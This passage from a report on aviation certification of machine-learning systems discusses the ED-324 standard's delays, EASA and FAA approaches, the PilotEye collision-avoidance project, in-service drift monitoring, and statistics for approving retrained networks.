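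The first edition covers models trained on labelled data and frozen before installation. It places the model inside a "machine-learning constituent", which also includes the software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. Engineers give this constituent requirements and an ODD, manage its data, train and verify the model, and then hand a full description of the model to the software or hardware team, which follows the conventional standards. The sequence resembles EASA's W-shaped process, and Issue 02 lists the committee's work as a source for refining EASA's means of compliance.

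Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reported that the committee had completed Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from members and non-members from 1 August to mid-September 2025.

The planned publication date of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of the working group's page on the EUROCAE website gave 31 December 2025. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE at an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report, published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

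The title has changed too. The consultation draft was called a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products that use AI, while the current title refers to "development and assurance considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning. The new wording is closer to the title of DO-178C, which also uses "considerations". It is narrower than the old wording because the committee can describe good development, but only a regulator can approve a product.

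Publication alone will not make ED-324 an accepted means of compliance. The FAA formally recognised DO-178C in July 2013, 19 months after RTCA published it in December 2011. If ED-324 is published on its currently planned date and recognition takes as long, manufacturers could rely on it from about the middle of 2028. They may also need the explanatory report and worked examples, which the committee plans to publish only in June 2027, together with a study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning.

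### The American route

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of objectives. The agency intends to work within the existing system of aviation rules, start with uses where errors matter least, learn from that experience before moving to more critical uses, and use industry standards where it can. An applicant cannot show compliance with principles, so the detailed requirements have to come from each project.

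When existing guidance does not settle a question, the FAA usually writes an issue paper that records the problem, the FAA's position, the applicant's position and the eventual agreement. Issue papers are normally confidential because they contain details of the applicant's design. The FAA can also write special conditions, which it publishes.

| | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Published expectations | Objectives in the Concept Papers | Principles in the 2024 roadmap |
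| Requirements for one project | Special condition, or a document called a certification review item | Issue paper, or special condition |
| General rules for learned functions | First proposal published in November 2025 | Apparently none |
| Industry standard expected | ED-324 | ARP6983, with the same content |

Under the European approach, a company can know most of what EASA will ask before it starts designing. But EASA wrote its objectives before anyone had shown how to meet them all, so an applicant may have to argue about an objective that no camera-based neural network can fully satisfy.

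The American route avoids that problem because the FAA and the applicant can agree on evidence that suits the product. A level D network is the simplest case because most existing guidance can apply to it unchanged. But other companies learn little from one applicant's issue papers, and researchers cannot check whether the FAA accepted a sound statistical argument. The FAA is gathering outside advice, including NASA's recommendations on evidence and Paul and colleagues' study of the Overarching Properties.

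For companies that sell in both markets, the difference between European and American requirements may be smaller in practice than on paper. Each regulator normally reviews the other's approval before accepting a product, so a manufacturer has to meet the stricter requirement on each point.

### The Avidyne and Daedalean project

PilotEye is the best-known attempt to certify a learned function in both the United States and Europe. The American avionics manufacturer Avidyne developed it with Daedalean to find other aircraft that a pilot may not have seen. It uses a neural network and three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side. *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (Thurber, 2022) reports that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type, and arranged for EASA to certify the system at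 the same time.

EASA issued its special condition four months later, explaining that recent certification projects had proposed using neural networks. It did not name the projects, but the date and class of aircraft are consistent with PilotEye.

The companies' expected date for approval has moved several times.

| Date of report | Expected certification |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2023 |
| 2024 | End of 2024 or early 2025 |
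| June 2025 | End of 2025 |

The 2024 estimate comes from Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, and the 2025 one from AIN (2025), an aviation news service. AIN also reported that the companies were seeking level C for PilotEye and for a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. Staff from both regulators had made several week-long visits to Daedalean and completed two of the four audits that normally accompany a software approval.

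Those audits usually follow the order of development, covering the plans first, then the requirements and design, then the testing, and finally the complete evidence. If the regulators kept to that order, by June 2025 they had reviewed how Daedalean planned and built the network but had not finished reviewing its test results. In that case, the main statistical question was still open three and a half years after the application.

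Level C usually corresponds to a major failure condition. If the network were assigned a tenth of the allowance for such a condition, showing by testing alone that it met this limit would take about three million hours without a failure. The companies have not published how much of the allowance they assign to the network or how they intend to support that figure. They can reduce the burden by arguing that pilots still have to look for traffic, so a missed aircraft leaves them no worse off than without the system, provided that they do not come to rely on it.

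In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. No approval appears to have been announced since. PilotEye would probably be the first, and Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before this project. PilotEye's repeated delays suggest that applying new objectives to a real product takes much longer than writing them.

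### Monitoring in service

An approval based on test data can become outdated even if the aircraft does not change, for example if an airline starts flying to snowier airports or if airports replace their runway lights. Engineers call such a change in the inputs data drift. EASA uses the related term "model drift" in Issue 02 and asks developers to look for it in recorded data. The recordings also support the manufacturer's continuing safety assessment and any accident investigation.

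Counting failures in service works well when the allowed failure rate is fairly high. An airline that makes 12,000 approaches a month with a runway finder that fails once in 1,000 approaches should see about 12 failures. If the manufacturer investigates whenever there are 19 or more in a month, and the failures are independent, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the failure rate doubles, the manufacturer has about an 87% chance of noticing within a month.

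The same method does not work for strict limits. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per approach, a fleet of 1,000 airliners making four approaches a day each would see about three failures a year, and a doubling to six could easily be chance. For such a component, comparing the conditions in service with the ODD is more useful, because a shift from 1% to 3% of approaches in low sun shows up within weeks, even if the network has not failed yet.

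Monitoring also needs a way to recognise failures. Crews will report a runway finder that shows nothing, but may not notice one whose centreline is three metres off. To detect such an error, the manufacturer would have to compare the network's output with a precise satellite position after the flight, and an aircraft without precise satellite positioning equipment could not provide this evidence.

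In its paper for the 2026 conference, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage falling performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also asks regulators to consider what they can review themselves and what may need independent assessment.

### Approving a retrained network

When monitoring reveals a weakness, a manufacturer would naturally add the new images to the training data and retrain the network, but it cannot release the new version freely. EASA wants strict version control so that only tested and approved models reach operation, and the FAA requires separate safety assurance for each new version.

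Both regulators classify changes to an approved design as minor or major, according to their effect on airworthiness. For ordinary software, engineers judge that effect partly by tracing the changed lines to the functions that depend on them, and they may not have to repeat every test. They cannot trace changes this way in a retrained network. They can reuse the requirements, the ODD, the inference code and most of the data records, but they have little basis for assuming that any of the old network's test results still apply.

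A direct comparison of the two versions could save some of the work. The new network's failure rate cannot exceed the old one's by more than the share of approaches on which the old network is right and the new one is wrong:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of approaches with a new failure

Engineers can run the old and new networks on recorded approaches and have people check only those where the outputs differ noticeably. If 2,995 randomly chosen approaches contain no new failure, the share of approaches with a new failure is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Most of the approaches need no labels, so a larger sample is practical. The inequality still requires a sound figure for the old network's failure rate, and the recordings must not include approaches that the team used for retraining.

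Frequent updates also require more test data under this comparison. If each version may fail up to one more time per 1,000 approaches than its predecessor, five updates could add up to five failures per 1,000, so engineers have to test against the original limit again from time to time. Each of those tests needs approaches that nobody has used to train or select any version. An airline supplies new approaches every day, but those in rare conditions accumulate slowly, and they are often the reason for retraining.
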